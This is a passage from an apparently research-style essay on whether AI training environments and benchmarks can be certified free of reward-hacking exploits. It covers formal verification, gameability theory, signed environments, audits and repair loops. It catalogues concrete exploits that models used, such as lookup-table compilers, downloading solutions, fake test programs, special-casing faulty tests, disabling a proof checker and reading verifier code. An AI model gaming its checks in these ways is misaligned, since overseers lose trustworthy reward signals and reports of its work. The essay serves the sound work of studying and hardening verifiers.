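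Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The hard part of such a system is the protocol by which the servers stay consistent, and this was what the developers had proved. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol bugs, and found 16:

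| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The proved protocols | 0 |
| The layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 |

One of the 11 bugs arose because a proved algorithm relied on the network to deliver each message exactly once. The actual network could deliver a message twice, so old data could overwrite new data. Another bug crashed code generated from a verified function when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The code ran out of memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

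The worst tool bug was in the code that read the prover's output. This code stopped reading at the first message and missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted something false.

By contrast, a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive.

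The same pattern appears in the recent case of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend in 2026. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run. The error affected every version of Lean up to then. The agent also found that a 156-byte archive falsely labeled as containing several exabytes of data would crash the program. The developers had proved nothing about the part of the program that reads archives.

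The proofs establish that the proved parts have no bugs if their assumptions hold, which no search can do. These searches provide evidence about how often the assumptions fail, and in every one of these projects the assumptions did fail.

### Cheaper proofs

Heiser thinks the labour behind seL4's proof made sense only because so many different systems can reuse the kernel. That much labour is hard to justify for training environments, because a developer may want thousands of them, change them often and use each one only briefly.

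AI agents could make this approach more practical by writing the proofs. A computer checks each step the same way regardless of who wrote it, so nobody has to trust the agent or follow its argument. Writing seL4's specification took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof. If agents did all the proving, people would only have to choose and check the specification and test the proof's assumptions.

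However, these remaining jobs become harder when the author of the proof will use any means to get it accepted. Fonseca and colleagues observe that it matters even more that verification tools are correct if the programmer is an adversary. An agent trained to produce accepted proofs is a policy trained against a verifier, and it could exploit a tool that accepts everything after a crash.

### Evidence that the policy cannot write

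Nobody has published a proof comparable to seL4's for a training environment, but some developers have begun designing environments to exclude whole kinds of exploit. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, starts from the fact that most verifiers check only the final state. In one task, the policy has to replace a billing service's leaked access key without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. A policy that opens the file anyway can leave the same final state as one that doesn't.

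Ghosh's environments therefore record what happens during each run. The policy can act only through monitored channels, and a program outside its reach digitally signs each command and network request before it takes effect. The program also signs an entry whenever the operating system reports that a forbidden file has been opened. The signatures expose any later change to the record. Afterwards, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from this record and the final state. It does not use the policy's account of what it did.

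Each requirement has its own part of the reward, which is either 0 or 1:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

The key-replacement task has seven parts, including revoking the old key, moving every program that used it to the new one without interrupting service, leaving the forbidden files unopened, and reporting truthfully. Failing any part makes the whole reward zero.

When Ghosh ran three Claude models on this task, they opened the forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts. Typically, the model searched the whole project, including the forbidden file, to check that no copy of the old key remained. Some models filtered the file out of the search results, but the search had already opened it. In ten of the 11 cases this was the only requirement the model failed, so a verifier that checked only the final state would have given the full reward. When Ghosh added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the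 rule and explained that searching a file counts as opening it, the models opened the file in none of 24 attempts.

### What the release gate proves

Before releasing a task, Ghosh tests the task's verifier with what the paper calls a release gate. Scripts run honest solutions, which must all score 1, and cheats, which must all score 0. The released tasks together have four different honest solutions and 40 different cheats, such as faking a test run or sending out a secret in coded form. Most of the cheats complete the task properly but add one forbidden step, so that only this step can explain the 0.

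Passing the gate shows that this version of the task handles those 44 cases correctly. The same record always produces the same reward, and anyone who has the record can recompute the reward. The design also covers some cheats that nobody has scripted. For example, a policy can't reword its command to hide that it opened a forbidden file, because the operating system records the opening. This holds only if the policy can't reach the signing program or get around the monitored channels, which Ghosh tested but didn't prove.

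For any other cheat, the gate is only a test, and earlier versions that handled all their scripted cheats correctly still had exploits. In one, a policy could add a fake copy of the testing program that printed a passing result. In another, a script could write the new secret backwards into a file and still earn full reward. Ghosh fixed each exploit found and added scripted cheats or other tests to catch it.

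At least one exploit remains. A second task asks for a small program and an honest report on its tests. One of the tests is faulty, and every correct program fails it. A policy can write a program that is correct except for a special case that satisfies the faulty test, then truthfully report that all the tests passed. Ghosh acknowledges that this would earn the full reward if the hidden tests don't check the special case. The advance certificate would therefore be false for this environment, even though it passed its gate.

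Ghosh also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcut in 127 attempts at eight tasks. By the rule of three, this limits the rate to about 2.4% for that model's ordinary behaviour on that mix of tasks. Only 16 of the attempts were on a task that Ghosh has released. The paper notes that a policy trained against these verifiers might find exploits that ordinary attempts don't. (Ghosh's company also licenses further tasks commercially, so it has an interest in the method looking good.)

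### The specification problem

Suppose someone did prove that a verifier meets its specification. Let S(b) be 1 if behaviour *b* satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The certificate's claim then requires two steps:

R(b) = 1 ⇒ S(b) = 1 ⇒ T(b) = 1

The proof shows that the verifier rewards only behaviour that meets the specification, but not that meeting the specification amounts to doing the task. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say a verified program simply has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that a specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so people can check it more easily. Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal.

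One of lean-zip's main theorems is a good example. It states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Imagine a training environment that asks for a compression program and pays for any program with a valid proof of this theorem. A policy could submit a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged and a "decompressor" that does the same. The theorem is true of this pair, and the proof is trivial. The policy would earn the reward through an exploit even though the proof checker had worked perfectly. (lean-zip's developers proved more than this one theorem.)

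The specification can't simply require the output to be smaller than the input, because no program can meet that requirement for every file. There are 2^n possible files of *n* bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to shrink to the same result, and the decompressor couldn't recover both. The specification would have to list which files should shrink and by how much, and that depends on what users will want to compress.

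Fonseca and colleagues found a gap like this in IronFleet, one of the three systems they studied. Its server was supposed to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. They disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't require the protection and hadn't intended it to. But Fonseca and colleagues say most users of such a system would have expected it.

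They recommend looking for gaps in a specification by breaking a program on purpose and seeing whether it still passes verification. Ghosh's scripted cheats test a reward in much the same way. Both methods can expose a bad specification but can't establish that a specification is complete.

The gap between the specification and the task almost closes when the task is itself formal. If a policy has to prove a given theorem and a proof checker assigns the reward, meeting the specification is the task. The remaining exploits would be in the checker and the software around it. If the theorem comes from a textbook, though, the developers also need to have translated it correctly into the checker's formal language.

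### When a stand-in reward can't be gamed

A developer might settle for a verifier that is roughly right, in the hope that higher reward would at least never mean worse work. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π gets from the stand-in, such as a test suite, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The stand-in is gameable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

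J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the stand-in is ungameable. (The longer paper's term is "unhackable".)

Take a policy with only two possible outcomes. It fixes the bug with probability *p* and otherwise submits a patch that does nothing. Its true average reward is *p*. If the tests pay *a* for a fix and *c* for the useless patch, the measured average is

J₁ = c + (a − c)p

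If *a* is larger than *c*, the two averages rise together and the tests are ungameable. If *a* equals *c*, the measured reward is constant and the policy learns nothing. If *a* is smaller than *c*, the tests reward failure.

A third outcome, the special-case patch, makes the tests gameable because its measured reward is 1 but its true reward is 0. A policy that fixes the bug 99% of the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.99 on both. A policy that always submits the special-case patch therefore gets a higher measured reward, even though it never fixes the bug.

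Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. A stand-in reward is ungameable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, provided that policies can vary their probabilities freely and neither reward is constant. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and if two such sums rank policies differently, some change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. An all-or-nothing verifier must therefore be right about every outcome if the policy can mix outcomes in any proportion. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only ones that act almost without randomness, doesn't help.

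The result changes if there is only a finite list of policies. If the policy in the example had to choose one of the three outcomes and always produce it, the tests would be ungameable, because they never rank two outcomes the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an ungameable stand-in with a different ranking. But that stand-in may become gameable if the true values change. For example, if a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is ungameable. If the kitchen were worth 3, the robot would get a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, even though cleaning the kitchen would be worth more.

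Ungameability is stricter than the certificate's claim, so the theorem doesn't rule out exploit-free environments. Suppose the tests reward one correct fix but reject another that is equally good, along with every bad patch. There is no exploit. But a policy that submits the accepted fix 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores higher than one that always submits the rejected fix, though it fixes the bug less often, so the tests are gameable. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict here, since training is unlikely to produce excellent behaviour that earns no reward, and that a gameable reward won't necessarily lead to reward hacking in practice. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

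*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which counts a trained policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards it repairs are safe in this sense. Such a guarantee is easier to obtain but would not support the certificate. If the base policy really fixed 20% of bugs, and the trained policy fixed 30% and used exploits on the other 70%, the true reward would have risen, so this definition would not count the result as reward hacking.

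## Whether the software record applies to training environments

Most of the evidence for the four views comes from ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and flight controls. The views differ first on how much of this evidence applies to training environments. A sceptic who cites four-year lifetimes assumes that exploits in training environments are as hard to find as flaws in Linux. Someone who trusts searching assumes that a developer can find and fix an environment's exploits until few remain, much as OpenBSD's developers seem to have done with some of its flaws. Training environments differ from ordinary software in several ways, some of which help the defender and some the attacker.

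### What the owner of an environment can do

A software company rarely sees attacks on its product because the program runs on other people's machines, but the owner of a training environment can record every command and reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 147 environments and audited the records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They looked for signs of exploits, such as commands that read the grader's files or identical scores across many sessions, which often mean that a constant answer earns credit. They also rebuilt the work behind the three best scores in each environment to see what it actually did.

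They had also audited the environments before training, but still merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run. Many of these fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks rather than exploits. Many kinds of problem first appeared in rollouts rather than in code review, so they called the policy "the most thorough auditor".

Seeing every rollout helps only if someone recognises the exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that this takes human experts or AI judges, and that the judges may fail. In the simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the same training record fits several incompatible accounts of which accepted answers were correct. If all of them were correct, correctness rose with the reward, but if some were not, it may have fallen. The owner therefore needs evidence from outside the training record, such as the judgments of a better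 verifier.

Once the owner of a training environment finds an exploit, a fix can take effect everywhere at once. Software fixes spread much more slowly. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, estimate that about 100 days after a typical fix comes out, half of the affected systems still lack it.

But a quick fix may close one exploit and leave another open. Zarov and colleagues removed later history from code repositories because the policy could look up the finished solution there. In a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions in one environment downloaded the code or the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

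A fix can also make a verifier reject legitimate solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had AI models repair verifiers. In one comparison, the researchers accepted repairs without checking that legitimate solutions still passed, and the share of ordinary attempts that earned the reward fell from 94% to 83%. With the checks, it stayed at 94%.

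The owner can also cancel the reward for an exploit, provided someone catches it before the policy's next update. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that reversing the reward can work better than cancelling it. If one exploit in a group of eight attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the exploit's advantage is +2.65. Resetting its reward to 0 makes all eight advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Setting it to −1 makes the exploit's advantage −2.65, so training discourages the exploit as strongly as it would have encouraged it. In general, the reversed reward is 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* the reward for failing.

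Finally, a released program has to withstand everyone who will ever attack it, while an environment may only have to withstand one policy for one training run. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must use more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. A software company can't know how many tokens attackers will use, but the owner of an environment can know how many the policy will use, because the owner decides how long to train. This advantage shrinks when developers publish their environments. A certificate for the several public environments that Zarov and colleagues used would have to hold for any policy that anyone trains in them.

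Monitoring, fixing flaws and cancelling rewards make it much easier to limit the damage from an exploit. But they don't help certify in advance that an environment has no exploits, because they only work once training has begun. The limited exposure is the only one of the owner's advantages that helps with certification.

### What makes environments harder to secure

Developers build environments quickly and in bulk, so each one gets little attention. The 147 environments in the Avalon-M1 run contained more than 2.2 million tasks, of which training used 30,509. A reviewer who spent one hour on each task used in training would need about 15 working years. Zarov and colleagues added many public environments partway through the run, as other developers released them, and had trouble with nearly all of the public ones. One collection lacked reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. The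 lack of scrutiny is a strong reason not to certify environments as free of exploits, since nobody can examine thousands of tasks as closely as people examine OpenSSL.

The policy also makes many attempts. Training lasted 200 steps, and each step used 16 rollouts per task, on 200 tasks at first and up to 900 later. That makes between 640,000 and 2.9 million rollouts, which averages roughly 4,400 to 20,000 per environment but only 21 to 94 per task. The number of attempts matters most for flaws in the parts that many tasks share, such as the sandbox or the grading program.

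Some of the resulting exploits were elaborate. In one environment, the policy had to write a C compiler and was graded on test programs it could see. To catch memorised answers, the grader changed the names and spacing in those programs. The policy ran an existing compiler on the visible programs and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the developers changed the programs more deeply, for example by adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

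Training then reinforces whatever earns reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured this by planting an exploit. The researchers asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The share of stories containing "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% before training to 47.7% after 100 steps, and was still rising. "Copper" started at 0.31% and reached half of the stories in 45 steps, while "midnight" started at 1.56% and reached half in 18 steps.

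The experiment doesn't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. With 128 rollouts per step, the model would have written about 20 stories containing "Tuesday" over the run even without reinforcement. The result therefore doesn't cover exploits so rare that the policy never produces them. It does show how fast an exploit can spread once the policy has produced it, and software has no real counterpart to that spread.

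How fast the exploit spreads also depends on how easily the model can earn credit honestly. In other runs, the model had to follow a list of writing rules. When it got credit only for following every rule, which it almost never managed, the planted word spread to half of its answers in 38 steps. When it got partial credit on a slightly shorter list, the same spread took 77 steps. An environment can therefore be fairly harmless for one policy and dangerous for a weaker one that can't yet do the task.

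### What counts as a flaw

A vulnerability violates a property that someone has stated, or that everyone would agree on if asked. For example, strangers should not be able to crash an OpenBSD machine. People may disagree about how serious a crash is, but they can check whether it happens.

Developers seldom write down exactly what the task is, so a verifier that accepts a wrong answer usually violates a property that nobody has stated. Even an attacker may mistake a correct solution for an exploit. When Rajan's attacker had not seen the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) turned out to be the gold patch, compared with only 4% when it had seen the patch.

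Other cases are unclear even to people who have all the facts. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, the policy bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by the market's odds. It may have remembered some results from its earlier training on text. That would break no rule, but a developer who wanted to teach forecasting would not want to reward it.

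Developers can sometimes turn an unstated property into a stated one. When Zarov and colleagues asked for a database server written from scratch in the language Rust, one submission was a short Rust program that started a server written in Python. They then defined "from scratch" through checks on the source code and the finished program, including a ban on starting other programs. This approach handles one property at a time, and developers often discover that a property is missing only after the policy has exploited the gap.

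Counts of exploits in an environment are likely to vary more between teams than counts of crashes in a program, because teams may understand the environment's task differently.

### The wrong programs and the wrong clock

Most vulnerability statistics come from large, old and heavily used programs. The lifetime study covered only projects with at least 100 catalogued vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk also tested widely used software. Much of it had already been fuzzed so thoroughly that new campaigns starting from the projects' own test inputs soon stopped making progress, so the researchers had to discard those inputs to have progress to measure.

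In such programs, earlier searchers have already removed most of the easy flaws. A new environment still has them, so a first search should find flaws much faster than we would expect from the software record. It is also far smaller than a browser, which should make a thorough search easier. New smart contracts are probably a closer match, since they are small and attackers can profit from breaking them, but reliable data on their failure rates is scarce.

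How thoroughly software has already been searched can matter more than the searcher's skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl, a library for transferring data, is among the most heavily audited in the world, and the same model found thousands of serious flaws in other software.

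Calendar time is a poor measure of searching, because a year can contain a handful of reviews or millions of tests. Lohn and Jackson convert one into the other with

N = ηT

where T is the time, η the number of attempts per unit of time and N the total number of attempts.

Suppose a flaw lasts four years on average in a project where someone takes a careful look at the relevant code once a week. Four years contain about 208 looks, so each look has about a 1 in 208 chance of finding the flaw. An automated search that takes 200 equally good looks a day would find it in about a day on average. If each automated look is only a tenth as likely to succeed, the average rises to about ten days, and the chance that the flaw survives a month is

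e^(−30 × 200 / 2,080) ≈ 6%

At the human pace, the flaw would have a 98% chance of surviving that month.

Such speed-ups do occur. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said AI models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. In the Avalon-M1 run, the time limit for a rollout rose from two hours to just over five. If every rollout had used its full time, even the lower estimate of 640,000 rollouts would total about 256 years, or 1.7 years of continuous work per environment. Most of that time presumably went into doing the tasks rather than looking for exploits.

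The conversion works only if the attempts differ from one another. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Lohn and Jackson describe how quickly discoveries dry up with

R = C × n^(−α)

where R is the rate of discovery at attempt *n* and C is the initial rate. A high α means that the searcher soon runs out of new flaws. For simple fuzzers, α was between 2 and 4, while for the crowd of people in a bug bounty it was about 0.4. The same formula works for weeks of searching. With an α of 2, extending a search from 10 weeks to 100 raises the total number of finds after the first week by only 10%. With an α of 0.4, it raises the total about fivefold.

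It is unclear where a policy in training falls on this scale. The policy can reason about the environment and try different approaches, as people in a bug bounty do. But training makes it repeat whatever has already earned reward, which leaves fewer attempts for anything new.

### Does the analogy need an adversary?

Security practitioners who write about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, think several lessons from software security transfer. *Security Mindset*, whose author has worked in computer security since 2000, warns against listing known attacks and blocking each one. One of the author's clients had the same flaw in its web forms every year because its programmers kept filtering out the latest attack without fixing the cause. The author prefers to make whole classes of flaw impossible, but found practical ways to do this for only about 80%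 of flaws in web applications. The author also guesses that few programs of any complexity could go a year without a payout if they offered a million-dollar bug bounty.

Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on Anthropic's Mythos tests, says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that deliberate attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case, because a failure that a determined attacker can't cause won't happen by chance either. But he warns that his own field wrote more than 9,000 papers about tiny changes to pictures that fool image classifiers, and made little progress. One published defence had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. Carlini changed a single character in the code that its inventors had used to attack it, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Defending image classifiers at least had a precise goal, which alignment often lacks.

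Some alignment researchers reject the comparison with security. A defence that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. They argue that a training algorithm does not plan or study defences, so a method that works 99% of the time should keep doing so, and a developer shouldn't need to rule out every possible failure.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies that training can act like an opponent without hostile intent. If the designers make a false assumption, such as that only a working fix can pass the tests, training pushes a capable learner toward behaviour that fits the facts instead.

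This reply is convincing for training environments. Nobody set out to defeat Zarov and colleagues' fix. The policy switched from the repository's history to downloads from GitHub because the downloads earned reward.

The objection is stronger about how often a policy uses the exploits it could find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one model still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but the other did so in fewer than 5%. Unlike a criminal, who will probably use a known way into a bank's computers, a policy may not use an exploit it could find, so a count of available exploits can overstate the harm from a training run.

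### What carries over

Dijkstra's logical point holds despite all these differences. A search can miss an exploit however old or large the program is, and whether or not anyone means harm. The 305 fixes that followed the audits of the Avalon-M1 environments are direct evidence that this is also a practical problem. In software, a new searcher finds exploits after another has stopped finding them. This pattern probably applies to training environments too, since it depends on how searchers differ rather than on what they search.

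The numerical rates from software do not carry over directly to training environments. The four-year vulnerability lifetimes and annual rediscovery rates come from research that measured effort in years and counted violations of stated properties in well-studied programs. To apply these rates to an environment, a developer would have to know how many attempts the policy will make, how varied those attempts will be and how capable the policy will become.

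Even a success rate measured on training environments depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Zeng and colleagues repaired 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and then had Claude Opus 5 try to cheat. Without access to the verifier's code, it succeeded in 12% of attempts, down from 70% before the repairs. When it could read the code, it succeeded in 63% of attempts on the same repaired tasks.

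## What audits of training environments have found and missed

The four views also disagree about whether an auditor will find the exploits that a policy will find. An auditor tries to cheat, can often read the verifier's code and usually stops after a few attempts at each task. A policy is only trained to earn reward and normally can't see the verifier, but it may attempt a task dozens of times while training reinforces whatever succeeds. If auditors find nearly all the exploits that policies go on to use, a clean audit is good evidence, but if they find different ones, a policy can still learn to cheat in an environment that passed a careful audit.

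Many of the environments researchers have audited are benchmarks, which developers use to measure models. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training environment, and developers also train on some of these benchmarks.

### The kinds of exploit that attackers find

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) assembled *Terminal Wrench*, a public collection of exploits. They started with 1,860 tasks in which a model works at a command line, for example to configure a server or train a small model. They told three leading models of early 2026 to pass the checks without solving the tasks, and did not let them read the verifier. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked hackable. A second round of attacks, with some checking by hand, confirmed 331 of them, about 18% of the original 1,860.

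The collection contains 3,632 successful hacks. These are the commonest types, and one hack can belong to several:

| Type of exploit | Share of hacks |
|---|---|
| Work that passes every test but does nothing useful | 62% |
| Making up the expected output without computing it | 29% |
| Meeting the wording of the task but not its purpose | 23% |
| Reading the verifier's code or the answers | 15% |
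| Replacing system tools or standard software | 12% |
| Using a trivially simple method that happens to pass | 9% |
| Changing files or data that the verifier relies on | 9% |

Most of these exploits work because the tests check too little, and they require no hacking skill. They are also specific to individual tasks, so a developer can't remove them all by fixing the software the tasks share.

Attackers sometimes solve the task by accident. A quarter of the 4,848 attempts that passed the checks in the second round were legitimate solutions, so counting every passing attempt as a hack would have overstated the number of hacks.

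### Forty-nine tasks and two attackers

Rajan dealt with this problem by running each suspicious patch beside the gold patch. A model wrote a short script that tried the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed the tests but gave a different result from the gold patch on any of these inputs.

The sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, proposed up to three patches for each task, at about three cents a task. Rajan then gave the same instructions to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran it three times.

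| Attacker | Hackable tasks in each run | Average rate | Average rate, counting only inputs named in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure, because a different result on a case the bug report describes is less likely to be legitimate than one on an obscure input. Rajan read the weaker attacker's patches and found one that was clearly a hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16%). Nobody read the stronger attacker's patches this way, so the 57.8% probably includes some legitimate alternatives.

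The bottom row comes closest to what a policy could do, although this attacker could still read the tests. But each run was a single sample of up to three patches per task, and a policy in training makes many more attempts.

### How often a clean result was wrong

Rajan's three runs with the stronger attacker make it possible to check how much a clean result from one audit is worth. Together, the three runs found 35 of the 49 tasks hackable. Suppose an auditor breaks some tasks and clears the rest. The share of cleared tasks that are in fact hackable is at least

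(35 − tasks the auditor broke) / (49 − tasks the auditor broke)

One run of the stronger attacker broke 28 tasks and found no exploit in 21. Other runs of the same model broke seven of those 21, so a third of the clean results were wrong. The weaker attacker broke 11 tasks and found no exploit in 38, but at least 24 of those 38 (63%) were hackable.

By this measure, 71% of the tasks were hackable. Among tasks where the weaker attacker found no exploit, 63% were still hackable. Among those where the stronger attacker found none, the share was 33%, which is a real improvement but far from proof that a task has no exploits. These percentages are minimums, because some of the 14 tasks that survived all three runs may have exploits that this model can't find.

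With only 21 cleared tasks, the true error rate for the stronger attacker could easily be anywhere from 17% to 55%. The calculation also uses the broad definition of hackable, and a stricter one would change all the numbers.

Repeating the same attack soon breaks few new tasks. Of the 35 hackable tasks, 29 were broken in at least two of the three runs and six in only one. Each run thus broke about two tasks that the other two missed, and a fourth would probably add about two more. Changing the attacker mattered far more, as it does in software. The first run with Sonnet 5.5 broke 28 tasks, while Sonnet 4 had broken 11.

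### Wrong answers from models that were not trying to cheat

One way to compare attackers with policies is to look at work that earned a pass without any instruction to cheat.

Rajan examined SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, which consists of attempts that passed their tasks' tests. Of 873 patches whose code differed from the known fix, 169 (19%) gave a different result on a case that the task described. A model reviewed these 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model's review suggests a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Similar checks on two other public training sets found rates of 5.4% and 2.3%.

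Some of these patches look like deliberate cheating. One detected the random numbers that the test used and returned stored answers. Others look like unfinished work, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. Intent hardly matters for training, because both kinds of patch earn the reward without completing the task.

Rajan also compared deliberate attacks with ordinary work on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The attacks broke 9 of 112 tasks, and Rajan wrote a test to close each exploit. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on the 103 tasks not already fixed or excluded. Twelve of these patches were wrong, and they came from eight tasks where the attacker had found nothing.

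This is direct evidence that auditors can miss what policies find. A model that is trying to do the task makes mistakes, and some of them happen to be ones that the tests don't catch. An auditor who only looks for shortcuts may never make such a mistake.

Only 12 of the 1,344 patches, or 0.9%, were confirmed wrong, which suggests that ordinary models seldom earn undeserved passes on this benchmark. But the figure depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge. In 542 cases, or 40%, the patch gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions required. Two models both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. Rajan notes that TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, used different models and rules and rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it checked.

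Leaderboard results are another way to test whether an audit picks out the right tasks. Across 134 models and agents, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that the stronger attacker hacked in one run and 25.7% on the rest. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can only hack tasks whose tests it can pass, and those tasks are easier for other models and agents too. When Rajan compared the hacked tasks only with others the attacker could pass, a modest difference remained. Weak tests may therefore have raised some scores, but pass rates alone can't confirm that an audit picked the right tasks.

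### Benchmarks after repair

If an audit finds exploits, developers can fix them and audit again. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of programming tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours on such a clean-up and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, an average of about 50 minutes for each of the 480.

Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the new version, SWE-bench Pro V2. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once with only the policy's view and once with access to the tests as well. It hacked 23 of the 100. Here Rajan counted a patch as a hack only if it failed an additional test that the correct solution passed. On another 35 tasks, the attacker's patch passed the tests, but the checks couldn't establish whether it was correct.

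Even after nearly an hour of skilled attention per repaired task, there were still exploits that a model could find in one or two attempts. Nobody ran the same attack on the old version, so the result doesn't show that the repair failed.

According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the maintainers of Terminal Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 after a community review and released the result as version 2.1. Rajan rebuilt 142 passing attempts by models on the older version, mostly on tasks with thin tests, and found four undeserved passes on two tasks. Version 2.1 did not fix the problem in either task.

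Repairs also need checking. In Rajan's first experiments, a model wrote new tests to block the known exploits. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the gold patch, so they would have penalized correct work. In one run, another model rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's later method kept a test only if the correct solution passed it and the exploit failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

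### Tasks that mostly held

Some collections were much harder to exploit. The same two-attempt attack broke 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal Bench 4.1, and only when the attacker could read the verifier. In one of the two, a mathematical proof, the attacker passed by switching off part of the proof checker. In Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps, the attack broke 1 of 67.

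Rajan then tried harder on the science tasks. An agent had up to an hour for each one and was told to work out how the grader behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It could not read the tests. It failed to exploit the grader on any of the 61 tasks it finished.

This is the best evidence so far that careful design can make exploits rare. By the rule of three, this agent would succeed in no more than about 5% of attempts on a similar mix of tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that these graders compare a result with a known scientific answer, which is hard to produce without doing the calculation. A test suite, by contrast, checks only a few of the many things a program should do.

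But a different kind of search found weaknesses the agent had missed. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 of the science tasks, damaged them in 780 ways, such as scaling the numbers or deleting values, and submitted them to the graders. Thirty-five graders rejected everything that was clearly wrong. Four accepted results that were off by more than the task allowed, including a map whose values were all 34% too high. Another accepted a table whose main answers were missing. The agent had attacked four of these five tasks and failed every time.

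These weaknesses are milder than most exploits, since a policy has to produce a correct map before it can scale it. But a policy that used a poor method and got a map 34% too high could earn full reward, and training would then reinforce that method.

### Attack, patch and attack again

A single round of repair leaves the developer with a changed verifier that nobody has attacked. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the whole cycle with three AI agents:

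1. A solver tries the original task up to four times, and the loop skips tasks that it can't solve.
2. A hacker makes up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust against this hacker.
3. If the hacker succeeds, a fixer studies the exploit and edits the verifier to reject it.
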